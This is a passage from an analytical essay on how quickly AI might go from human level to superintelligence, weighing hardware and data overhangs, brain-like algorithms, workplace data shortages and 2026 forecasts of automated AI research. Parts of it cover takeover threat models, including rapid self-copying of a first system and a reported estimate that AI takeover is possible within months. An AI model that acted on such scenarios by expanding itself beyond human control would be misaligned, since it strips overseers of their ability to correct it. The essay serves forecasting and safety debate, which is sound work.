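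If good software follows quickly once there is enough hardware, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They will have little left to run more copies, and the system can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. If the software takes decades longer, hardware will keep improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, after a ten-year delay the same budget would buy about 58 times as much computing power as the AI needs, and after thirty years almost 200,000 times as much.

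Sandberg concludes that an early arrival should be gradual and a late one sudden, and that a late but smooth arrival is hard to argue for coherently. He leans towards thinking that software is the bottleneck. Hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not become radically more intelligent. He suggests that some discoveries have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year might achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten.

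The previous section has examples of both cases. Backpropagation arrived long before the hardware that made it powerful, so there was no overhang in 1989. In chess, desktop computers were powerful enough years before anyone had written software that could beat Kasparov on one. But Sandberg treats the software as either missing or finished, while chess programs improved steadily for decades.

### Why earlier systems might have used it up

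One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* asked how a system could reach human level without having already read most of the internet. A less intelligent system would presumably have learned from the same text while still learning to read well. Its developers would also have bought more hardware if hardware was cheap and helped. On this view, each early version uses part of the overhang of hardware and text, so little remains for the first version that reaches human level.

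Another participant answered that systems below some level might not be able to read at all, or that the right algorithm might not work until it was complete. The same person admitted that the sudden jump in ability would then need its own explanation. A third participant thought that both overhangs were probably used up already, and added that each could be used only once.

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) makes the general case for gradual progress. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build slightly worse AI first. That AI would already be extremely useful and would change the economy before anything better arrived. Christiano expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

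A doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the world economy's normal rate, though people call this a slow takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about the dispute, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021. Yudkowsky agreed that worse versions come first but thought they might not be useful. An hour before the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, sustained a chain reaction, it almost worked but was useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers' earlier machines were not just slightly slower airplanes. A worse version uses up an overhang only if somebody has a reason to run it at full scale.

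Christiano's account fits language models much better. Each success from GPT-2 onwards led developers to buy more chips and collect more text. By the time models could solve open problems in mathematics, their developers were already training them in some of the world's largest data centres and had used most of the good public text. A new language-model algorithm that needed a thousand times the hardware of a 100,000-chip data centre would need 100 million chips, more than any developer could get quickly.

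Even a developer with no spare chips would have an overhang as soon as it finished training. This is one of the objections in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The size of this overhang follows from the rule of thumb used earlier. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes $6ND$ operations, and producing one token afterwards takes $2N$. If training lasts $T$ seconds and each copy produces $r$ tokens a second, the training chips can run

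$$\frac{6ND/T}{2Nr} = \frac{3D}{Tr}$$

copies. The data-centre model from the earlier table read 15 trillion tokens in about 4.5 million seconds. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, its 25,000 chips could run a million copies. The true number might be ten times lower, because chips are usually less efficient at producing text than at training. So a developer that has only just enough hardware to train its first highly capable system will still have a large workforce of them the next day.

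The same page describes how a system that occupied much of the world's hardware might create a new overhang by designing better algorithms and chips. A human body runs on about 100 watts, while a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city. That leaves a lot of room to improve efficiency, though nobody knows how much of that improvement a first system could achieve.

### A brain in a box in a basement

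Byrnes thinks that language models have used up the overhang only for algorithms like their own. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models lack a fairly simple, undiscovered core of intelligence, and that developers compensate with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. He points out that people build billion-dollar companies from scratch without help from a more intelligent species. When he wrote, no AI could do this without people, and he didn't expect that any language model ever would.

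Byrnes cites the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as proof that such an algorithm exists. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm that starts with no knowledge, and people have used this same design to invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the layers do, but nobody has turned one into a program that does what a cortex does. He concludes that at least one very powerful algorithm remains undiscovered.

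Byrnes guesses that such an algorithm could reach human level on about one gaming graphics card, even when training from scratch. In practice, he expects researchers to use around ten AI chips and finish in a couple of weeks. That timescale is optimistic on the assumptions used here. Fitting 20 years of learning into two weeks means learning 520 times faster, and ten AI chips provide only 40 times the assumed requirement of 10¹⁴ operations a second. The remaining factor of 13 would have to come from skipping sleep and other things children do that machines don't need to.

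This hardly affects his main point, because 130 chips would provide the full amount. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ operations a second come to about 6 × 10²² operations. Another commenter puts the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000, so the twenty years would cost around $42,000. Researchers would need many training runs, most of them failures, but a small company could pay for a hundred. The researchers would also have to find a way for one system to learn from many experiences in parallel, which no brain can do.

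Byrnes then argues that very little research separates the first impressive system of this kind from superintelligence. He estimates 0 to 30 person-years, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models. A language model reaches roughly human level by imitating human text, and improving on that text is harder. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself from the beginning, as AlphaZero did in chess. He expects any system that can reach human level this way to keep improving with a bit more training.

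Another of his examples is the deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one. He argues that a language model trained on text without grammar wouldn't start producing grammatical sentences, because it would have no grammar to imitate.

Developers could also improve a brain-like system in obvious ways, by giving it more neurons, running it faster, making it more curious than most people, and copying it. If they got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers on the details of real brains, most of which nobody can use until someone understands the main principle. These papers would be a different sort of content overhang from Bostrom's, since people would use them to improve the algorithm rather than to teach the system facts.

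In terms of Bostrom's formula, Byrnes expects resistance to be low. Forecasters who expect language models to improve explosively usually assume that resistance is high and rising, but that AI researchers will supply even more effort. Byrnes's forecast doesn't depend on AI improving itself, though he thinks it would. He expects the passage from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent to take at most two years, and perhaps no longer than a single training run.

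Byrnes does not claim that the first system would know everything. It might be unable to answer a question about cryptocurrency, for example, if nobody had taught it the subject. But a large group of fast copies could spend a day reading about it and gain better-than-expert knowledge. So in his scenario, missing information limits the system on its first day, but the system overcomes that limit because the information is already on the internet.

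### The missing bottleneck

Byrnes argues that anyone who expects gradual progress has to name a bottleneck. Each possible improvement might come early and make up for a weakness elsewhere, but something still has to slow progress down. That bottleneck must let the new kind of AI do impressive work, yet keep it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of research. He says he can't think of anything that fits.

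Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1* that the first version of the new algorithm might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. In that case, making it as efficient as a brain would take years of ordinary research. Long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody would train a weaker system on a huge cluster and use it to automate much of AI research.

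On the figures above, 1,000 human lifetimes of learning come to about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is close to the data-centre run in the earlier table, so the largest AI companies could train such a system today, but a team in a basement could not. Whether a basement team could ever do it depends largely on how efficient the first good version is. Greenblatt's figure of 1,000 lifetimes is an illustration, and neither it nor Byrnes's figure of a single card is based on measurement.

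Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core means quick development. He writes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but researchers still took many years to get from that core to current systems. He adds that developers could combine an early brain-like algorithm with language models or train it to imitate people, which would make it useful sooner and at a lower level of capability. Byrnes replied that imitation might hinder understanding. Alice would understand less if she automatically repeated whatever Bob said than if she asked him what he meant. Greenblatt answered that people do learn a lot from one another's examples, and that a machine could make more use of them because it can see far more.

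Greenblatt used the Go programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero to estimate how quickly a new kind of system might pass through the human range. He puts a skilled player two standard deviations above the average player and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above. Each tenfold increase in compute seems to have added two to four standard deviations, so going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. For general AI, he expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same improvement would take around 40,000 times as much.

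These numbers support Greenblatt if the first skilled system already fills a large cluster, because nobody could quickly find 40,000 clusters. They support Byrnes if the system runs on one gaming card, because a data centre with 100,000 AI chips has well over 40,000 times the computing power of that card. The hardware for the entire climb would then already exist.

Another commenter gave a reason to expect many intermediate versions. Evolution works by small steps and keeps only changes that help, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre general AI, and need years to find the others. Someone replied that engineers who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might get nothing to work until they fitted the last piece, even though the engine had evolved from cruder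 ones. Byrnes answered that a half-finished version would do nothing that language models couldn't already do, so it would impress nobody.

That answer is stronger now than when he gave it, because language models have improved so much that a new kind of AI must do more to impress people. A brain-like program as clever as a ten-year-old would have amazed people in 2015, but today it might attract little money and run only on its inventors' machines, so the overhang would remain. However, part of Byrnes's result is true by definition. If "impressive" means better than the best existing AI, and existing AI is already very good, then the distance from impressive to superintelligent must be shorter.

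The cortex is good evidence that a different algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that researchers would go straight from a poor version to an excellent one. The case for a jump assumes that the missing parts would suddenly fit together, and nobody knows whether they would. One commenter even doubted that the algorithm is very different. Several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but no better, which might mean that scale matters more than design. Another commenter replied that the alternatives might all share the same weakness.

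### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

One objection to Byrnes is that somebody would have found such a powerful algorithm by now. He answered in 2025 that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a long-standing million-dollar prize.

Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, with the Lean proof that Maier describes, so it is no longer an example of an unsolved problem. It still shows that very able people can fail to find a solution for a long time, in this case 167 years. Byrnes had imagined a critic saying that companies would have solved it if they had spent billions on the problem, and replied that this was possible but not certain. AI companies have now spent far more than that on systems that can do mathematics, and one of those systems found the proof.

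The identity of the solver is a bigger problem for Byrnes. He expected language models to remain helpful research tools, like programming software and search engines, and he didn't expect them to discover the next kind of AI. A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is more than a search engine, and such models could plausibly help find a new learning algorithm. But finding a learning algorithm differs from proving a theorem, because a computer can check a proof, whereas researchers have to test a learning algorithm by training a model with it.

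Byrnes wrote that he might not care if a language model discovered the algorithm, since the dangerous period would begin afterwards either way. But it would matter a lot for premise 4, because the strongest models belong to companies that have huge data centres and already store most of the public text. If one of those models found the algorithm, the first designers would have enough hardware and recorded knowledge.

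### Used up for one algorithm, waiting for another

The size of the overhang depends on how much hardware and recorded knowledge the new algorithm needs when it first works. The table compares a better language model with a brain-like system, using Byrnes's estimate of ten chips for training and one adult's lifetime supply of words.

| | Better language model | Brain-like system |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the first good version | 100,000 AI chips | 10 AI chips |
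| Possible increase using one 100,000-chip data centre | None | 10,000-fold |
| Text it has learned from | 15 trillion tokens or more | 200 million tokens |
| Possible increase using 15 trillion tokens | None | 75,000-fold |

The two overhangs would also reinforce each other. If the 400,000 copies from the earlier example each read 250 words a minute without a break, they could get through 15 trillion tokens in about eleven weeks, with each copy reading around 250 books. Developers would then have either one system that combined what the copies had learned or, if merging wasn't possible, 400,000 specialists who could ask one another questions. Either result would be much more capable than the limited system in the original argument, at least in subjects that people have written about.

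Language models have made this hardware overhang much larger. Greenblatt notes that the data centres built for them would still be there if someone discovered a new algorithm. According to If Anyone Builds It, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2023 for developing AI quickly to prevent an overhang, and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Language models use most of those chips, but if a new algorithm needed only a few, the rest would already be available to run it.

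Premise 4 therefore fails if a large company finds the algorithm, or if a small team finds one as efficient as Byrnes expects. It holds best for a small team whose algorithm needs tens of thousands of chips. That team would have the text on its own disks but would have to persuade someone to lend it a data centre. If it published its method to attract attention, as Byrnes expects such researchers to do, a company that already owned the chips could train the first large version without the team.

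## How long the first system would stay limited

Premise 5 is that the designers could not quickly get whatever their first system lacked. A shortage of chips and a shortage of data would take very different amounts of time to fix. A small team might store all the public text but have too few chips, while a company with plenty of chips might have no record of how a factory manager spends the day.

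The table lists six ways the limits could loosen after a system first works. Its rates describe today's AI industry, and a new algorithm could change most of them.

| What changes | How fast | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| More hardware | 3.75-fold a year for the whole field, or days for a team that can rent chips | Chips that nobody has made |
| Cheaper running | 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task | Ability beyond the first system's |
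| Copying | A million copies in half an hour, if the machines are ready | Skills the original lacks |
| Better algorithms | About threefold a year, or faster if AI does the research | Facts about the world |
| Reading | Half a day for a thousand books on 25,000 chips | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Learning on the job | Perhaps six months before a new employee is useful | Results that take years to appear |

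The hardware figure combines Genewein and colleagues' estimates for compute per dollar and for spending. A team that grew only as fast as the field would need about five years to make up a thousandfold shortage.

Copying is much faster. A terabyte of parameters takes 80 seconds to cross a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. If enough machines are available and each one that receives the model passes it on, the number of copies doubles every 80 seconds and reaches a million in under half an hour.

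Reading is also fast for a team with a data centre. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter data-centre model from the first table had not been trained on any medical books. A thousand books contain about 150 million tokens, so training on them once would take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10⁸), or 4.5 × 10²⁰, operations. The data centre's 25,000 chips could do that in 45 seconds. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models need about 1,000 exposures to a fact to store it efficiently. A thousand passes would take 12.5 hours in the data centre, but more than seven weeks for a team with 250 chips.

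Algorithms could improve faster once AI does much of the research. Forethought roughly calculates that if AI multiplies research labour by ten, and labour accounts for half of progress and compute for experiments the other half, software would improve about three times as fast ($10^{0.5}$). A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would then become a 27-fold one.

### Cheaper running and scarcer memory

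The first system to reach a given level of ability may be extremely expensive to run. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. It made about a thousand attempts at each puzzle, at a cost that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later estimated at $4,500 per puzzle. A year after o3's result, ARC Prize found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent at $11.64 per puzzle, about 390 times less.

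That is a steep fall even for AI, and developers had a year to train on similar puzzles. In a 2025 analysis of several tests, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year. So if the cost of each answer were the first system's only limit, that limit might last a year or two. A general system that cost as much per task as o3 did would have few buyers at first, but the number would rise sharply as the price fell.

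Developers with money can't always buy storage, though. In 2026 demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce, which raised the prices of phones and computers too.

The shortage would hardly affect the first copy of a new system, because a terabyte fits in the memory of 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. It would affect a large workforce of copies much more. The 25,000 chips that trained the data-centre model could run a million copies, by the earlier count of arithmetic operations. But in the typical design described earlier, a copy needs about 49 gigabytes to keep one book in working memory. A million such copies would fill the memory of about 600,000 chips, 24 times as many as the training used. Newer designs need less working memory, but memory would still be the tighter limit even if they needed only a fifth as much.

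New memory factories take years to build, so premise 5 holds for a newcomer in 2026 that needs large amounts of fast storage. It applies far less to a company that signed its supply agreements early.

### Loosemore and Goertzel's replies

In January 2011 Anders Sandberg asked the members of a mailing list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself. His candidates included hardware, bandwidth and gathering evidence by experiment. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel discussed his list in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) and argued that none of them would prevent an explosion.

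Loosemore and Goertzel granted that hardware could slow the start. If the first system needed a world-class supercomputer, a massive effort could produce perhaps hundreds of such machines, but probably not a million within a couple of years. This shortage would limit how many times an AI that became an expert could be copied to form a community of experts. They expected falling costs, and chips designed with the AI's help, to make up for the slow start later.

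By their figures, the start could be very slow. They imagined a first system might take five years to double its intelligence if it needed unusual and expensive hardware, and two months if it ran open-source software on ordinary machines. The intelligence explosion they describe ends at up to 1,000 times human level, or about ten doublings. At a constant pace, that would take 50 years in the first case and 20 months in the second. They expected the pace to quicken, so 50 years is too long, but a first system on rare hardware could still stay limited for much of a decade.

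On bandwidth, they thought separate copies would seldom have to wait for one another, because AI research divides into many parts. A single system might have more trouble, because if every item in its working memory had to connect to every other, doubling the items would roughly quadruple the connections. They replied that the system could first become faster instead of deeper, since neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond and electronics can do so far more often. This has held up fairly well. The chips that run language models spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, but the models still write faster than people talk.

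Their answer on slow experiments is more doubtful. They argued that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of good researchers, not about how long experiments take. They thought it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of available talent and experimental speed at the same time. With more talent, they argued, researchers would find quicker experiments, perhaps by replacing one slow measurement with many tiny ones.

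The coincidence argument makes it likely that experiments can go faster than they do now, but it doesn't show how much faster. It also fails in fields where companies do complain that natural processes slow them down. A drug company, for example, would like to learn in an afternoon what twelve weeks of treatment do to a patient's lungs.

Loosemore and Goertzel also use "the first AGI" to mean a system that can compete with the best human minds, and their explosion begins when "a sufficiently well qualified AGI turns up for work" at an AI laboratory. They deliberately leave out the earlier period when the system is learning enough to qualify for that work, which is largely what Premise 5 is about.

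### How much expertise needs experience

Kaj Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, used research on human experts to ask how long an AI would take to become an expert. An experienced firefighter looks at a garage fire and knows at once what matters and what will probably happen next, while a novice has to reason it out and often gets it wrong. People develop the firefighter's ability through practice, but only if they find out how well they did.

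People in some professions hardly ever find out whether their judgements were right. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison in which weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists do not. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether it rained, whereas an intelligence analyst may never learn whether a judgement was right. A first system with no experience would therefore be at a smaller disadvantage in the professions where people perform badly, because those people have learned so little from their own experience.

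Sotala then argues that an AI could get much of its feedback from records. Serious chess students spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They guess each grandmaster's next move, look it up, and try to understand what they missed. An AI could do the same with millions of recorded conversations, predicting what each person will say next and checking. It would need new experiments in fields such as physics, but it could begin with fields that don't require them, such as mathematics and software security.

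He found no minimum time for reaching superhuman ability, apart from trivial physical limits, and concluded that days or weeks remained plausible. But failing to find a minimum is weak evidence that the time would be short. Chess games also differ from conversations, because a student who prefers another move to the grandmaster's can play on from there and see what happens. If an AI would have answered a customer differently, the recording can't show how the customer would have reacted. Records are therefore more useful for learning to predict than for learning to act, except where someone in them happened to try the same thing.

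Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects an AI to get this practice at work. In November 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a superintelligence might resemble a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who doesn't know very much. Its owners would send it to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn by trial and error. He pointed out that a human being isn't an AGI either, if that means knowing how to do everything, because people have a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they need it.

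On its first day, such a system would have the best learning algorithm in the world but would be limited in the sense that it couldn't yet beat the best experts. It might not stay limited for long. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, estimated that a new employee at Sutskever's company probably becomes useful within six months. He suggested that copies of the system could each learn a different job and then pool their knowledge, which people can't do, so that the combined system could do every job even if nobody improved its algorithm. Sutskever thought that very rapid economic growth might follow, but he wouldn't predict how rapid, because the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds.

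### Reed's case for waiting

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026) argues that this learning at work would be the slow part. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests without becoming much better at anything else.

He starts by observing that models become good at what they can practise. They are very good at programming because the internet contains an enormous amount of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs, it contains only descriptions and advice. As Reed puts it, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and a Series B is a round of investment in a start-up). Training on such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess. He guesses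 that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to work tens of billions of hours to supply the missing programming data.

Reed says a more efficient learner doesn't solve this problem, because it can't learn from records that don't exist. Of the four kinds of missing information described earlier, he means facts that nobody has recorded and facts that don't exist until people act.

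Simulation doesn't solve it either. The designer of a simulated job has to know what success looks like, and even in programming the tests can mislead. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the submissions accepted by the automatic grader of SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. In a market, success also depends on what millions of people will choose, which nobody knows in advance. Reed spends weeks planning for each game of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and finds his plans useless within five minutes because the other players do something he didn't expect.

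He isn't convinced that the AI Sutskever imagines, which starts with little knowledge but learns superbly, could become superintelligent in an isolated data centre. Researchers need varied problems to find out whether one learning algorithm is better than another, and the data centre wouldn't have them. Superintelligence would therefore have to wait until businesses had used AI widely and shared the results.

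His point about records is strong, and the history of programming models supports it. His point about simulation is weaker for some of his examples. He mentions that Claude writes well about Dominion, a popular card game, but doesn't play it very well. Unlike selling software or running for office, Dominion has exact rules, so a program could practise it against itself without any deployment.

### Forethought's three shortages

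In a September 2026 essay, Forethought accepts that data could run short, and considers which kind would run short and when. A developer may lack quantity (more of the same sort of data it already has), quality (better examples of skills the data already covers), or coverage (examples of skills missing from the data, such as operating a particular factory machine).

The essay divides the future into three phases. Developers first scale up their models until AI matches human AI researchers. Then AI improves AI software in a software intelligence explosion, while the stock of chips hardly grows. After that, AI spreads through the economy and learns thousands of specific jobs.

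All three shortages could cause delay in the first phase. The limited supply of text already reduces the benefit of larger training runs. Developers have plenty of code to train systems on, but little material that teaches good judgement about which experiment to run. If practice on one research task doesn't help much with others, developers may have to build training material for nearly every part of the work.

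The quantity of data matters little in the second phase, because better software gets the same ability from less data. Quality becomes harder to improve. Developers can now pay experts for good examples. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at around $150 an hour, to build financial models as examples. Once AI is better than any banker, bankers can't provide better examples, so AI has to produce them by thinking for longer. Data on new subjects will also be scarce. If AI invents a replacement for the transformer, nobody will have written millions of explanations of the new design, and AI may be worse at using its own invention than it was at using the transformer. AI can write the explanations itself, but this takes time and compute.

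Forethought concludes that such shortages would slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In its illustration, AI without these shortages would take four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If shortages made each step take 50 per cent longer, the steps would take six months and one and a half months, so the second would still be four times as fast as the first.

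This depends on the penalty being about the same at each step. Let $q$ be the length of a step divided by the length of the one before it, so that progress accelerates if $q < 1$. If the penalty grows by a factor $g$ from one step to the next, the ratio becomes $gq$, and acceleration stops once

$$gq \ge 1$$

In the illustration $q$ is one quarter, and the penalty would have to quadruple at every step. If $q$ were 0.8, growth of 25 per cent per step would be enough. Forethought expects a steady penalty because every step after human level lacks human examples equally. That seems reasonable for missing explanations but less obvious for tests, because people may find it harder and harder to tell whether a system far beyond them has improved.

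The essay also mentions a shortage that could stop the acceleration altogether, but classes it as a shortage of compute. Some improvements work better in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, so progress could be slower if training compute were held constant. If it were half as fast, each doubling of research effort would bring half as many doublings in software efficiency. Acceleration requires more than one doubling in efficiency per doubling of effort, so an estimate of 1.6 would fall to 0.8 and progress would stop accelerating.

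A reader raised a different doubt. Research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, and perhaps only a learner as efficient as a human can do that. If so, the explosion couldn't begin until somebody had already built such a learner, which Forethought expects the explosion itself to achieve.

### Recording a thousand people

For the third phase, Forethought proposes making the missing records. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have 300 years of recorded experience of that job to learn from.

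The arithmetic is right. A thousand people times four months is 4,000 months, or 333 years. Four months of full-time work is about 690 hours per person, or 690,000 hours altogether. If becoming an expert takes 20,000 hours, as assumed earlier, that would be enough for about 35 experts.

The value of the recordings depends on how efficiently the system learns from them. Forethought estimates that today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. A system that needed 100,000 times as much experience as a person would get the equivalent of seven hours, about one working day, from the 690,000 hours of recordings. This is too pessimistic for a model that already knows a lot, but it shows why the plan first needs a much better learning algorithm. Forethought expects the software intelligence explosion to produce one, and doesn't argue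 that the plan would work without that explosion.

Three hundred years of experience in four-month pieces also differs from a long career, because no recording would show a full year of farming or what became of a bridge design ten years later. The recordings would cover different stages of many projects, and a good learner could piece some of them together. It would still miss the connection between a decision and a result that came after the recording ended.

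Employers may refuse to take part. Many see their data as their main advantage over competitors, and AI companies currently win customers by promising never to train on it. Forethought expects that AI companies could pay enough to persuade them, or could train a separate system for each customer. But it gives an example in which payment fails. A bread firm, a butter firm and a cheese firm in the sandwich business each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profit rises to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, and the third firm can demand $4 of that because everyone needs what it has. If all three sold, at least one would get $3 or less, so it would do better by holding out. The other two would then share only $1, less than the $2 they started with.

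### Where Reed and Forethought part

The two essays reach different conclusions, but they agree that AI would need data from real workplaces before it could do most real jobs, and that a trained model's skills don't transfer very far to new fields. Most of their disagreement about what happens next comes from three assumptions.

| Assumption | Reed | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Will a learning algorithm developed on computer tasks work in ordinary jobs? | Nobody could tell from inside a data centre | Very probably, as the transformer's spread from text to images and robots suggests |
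| Can watching replace doing? | Mostly not, since AI has to act and see the result | Largely, with a good enough learner |
| How fast will workplaces supply data? | Through a long and expensive grind of deployment | Within months, once competitors start doing it |

Forethought has the stronger argument about learning algorithms. The human one evolved among hunter-gatherers but also works for accountancy. A company could also develop an algorithm on programming and mathematics, then test whether it learns unfamiliar games and obscure office software just as quickly, which answers much of Reed's worry about testing. Reed's argument about learning by watching and doing is stronger, for the same reason that recorded conversations are an imperfect way to learn. Nobody has good evidence yet about how quickly data would be shared. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in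 competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

Missing workplace data might hold back a first system for about a year if Forethought is right, or for many years if Reed is right. In either case, the system could already be far better than people at mathematics and programming.

### From automated research to superintelligence

Forecasts of the second phase became much shorter in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent three months inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project had reported in August that its forecasts had hardly changed. After METR's report, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,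 2026) revised them sharply.

They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By their rough definition, a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen in 2027, they will be less than a year apart.

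| Forecast | Automated AI research | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Probably 2027 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, with a chance of 35 to 65 per cent |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, which they cite | 2027 | Superintelligence about a year from November 2026, if a software intelligence explosion happens |
| Patel | Within a couple of years, possibly months | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
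| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50 per cent for 2027 | Better than people at all digital tasks soon afterwards |

The last two rows come from Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*. Reed had named Patel as an ally who expected superintelligence to come through wide deployment, and earlier in 2026 Patel would have put it most of a decade away. The results in mathematics changed his mind. He thinks the same persistent testing of combined ideas will work even better in AI research, because a laboratory needs a training method to work but doesn't need anybody to understand it. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who had long argued for gradual progress, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

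These forecasts concern companies that already have data centres and most of the public text, so they are weak evidence about a small team with a new algorithm. Byrnes's estimate for that case, zero to two years, is similar but rests on different reasons. The forecasts are also not independent, since they share much of their evidence and four of the forecasters were reacting to the same METR report. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say that their modelling may contain errors. They now infer a speed-up to which they gave less than a 4 per cent chance in even their most aggressive forecast of the summer. This is a reason to trust the new numbers only loosely, as they could be too high or too low.

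The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks will speed up overall progress at all. He points out that many software companies now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet they release new versions only moderately faster, and it remains unclear how much their users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the necessary but hard-to-specify work between tasks, and so to remain the bottleneck even when AI can do every task anyone can describe. METR's estimate of a doubling in speed counts somewhat against him, since it concerns the progress of a whole company and not the output of single researchers. But a doubling is far from an explosion, and the work between tasks leaves few records for an AI to learn from.
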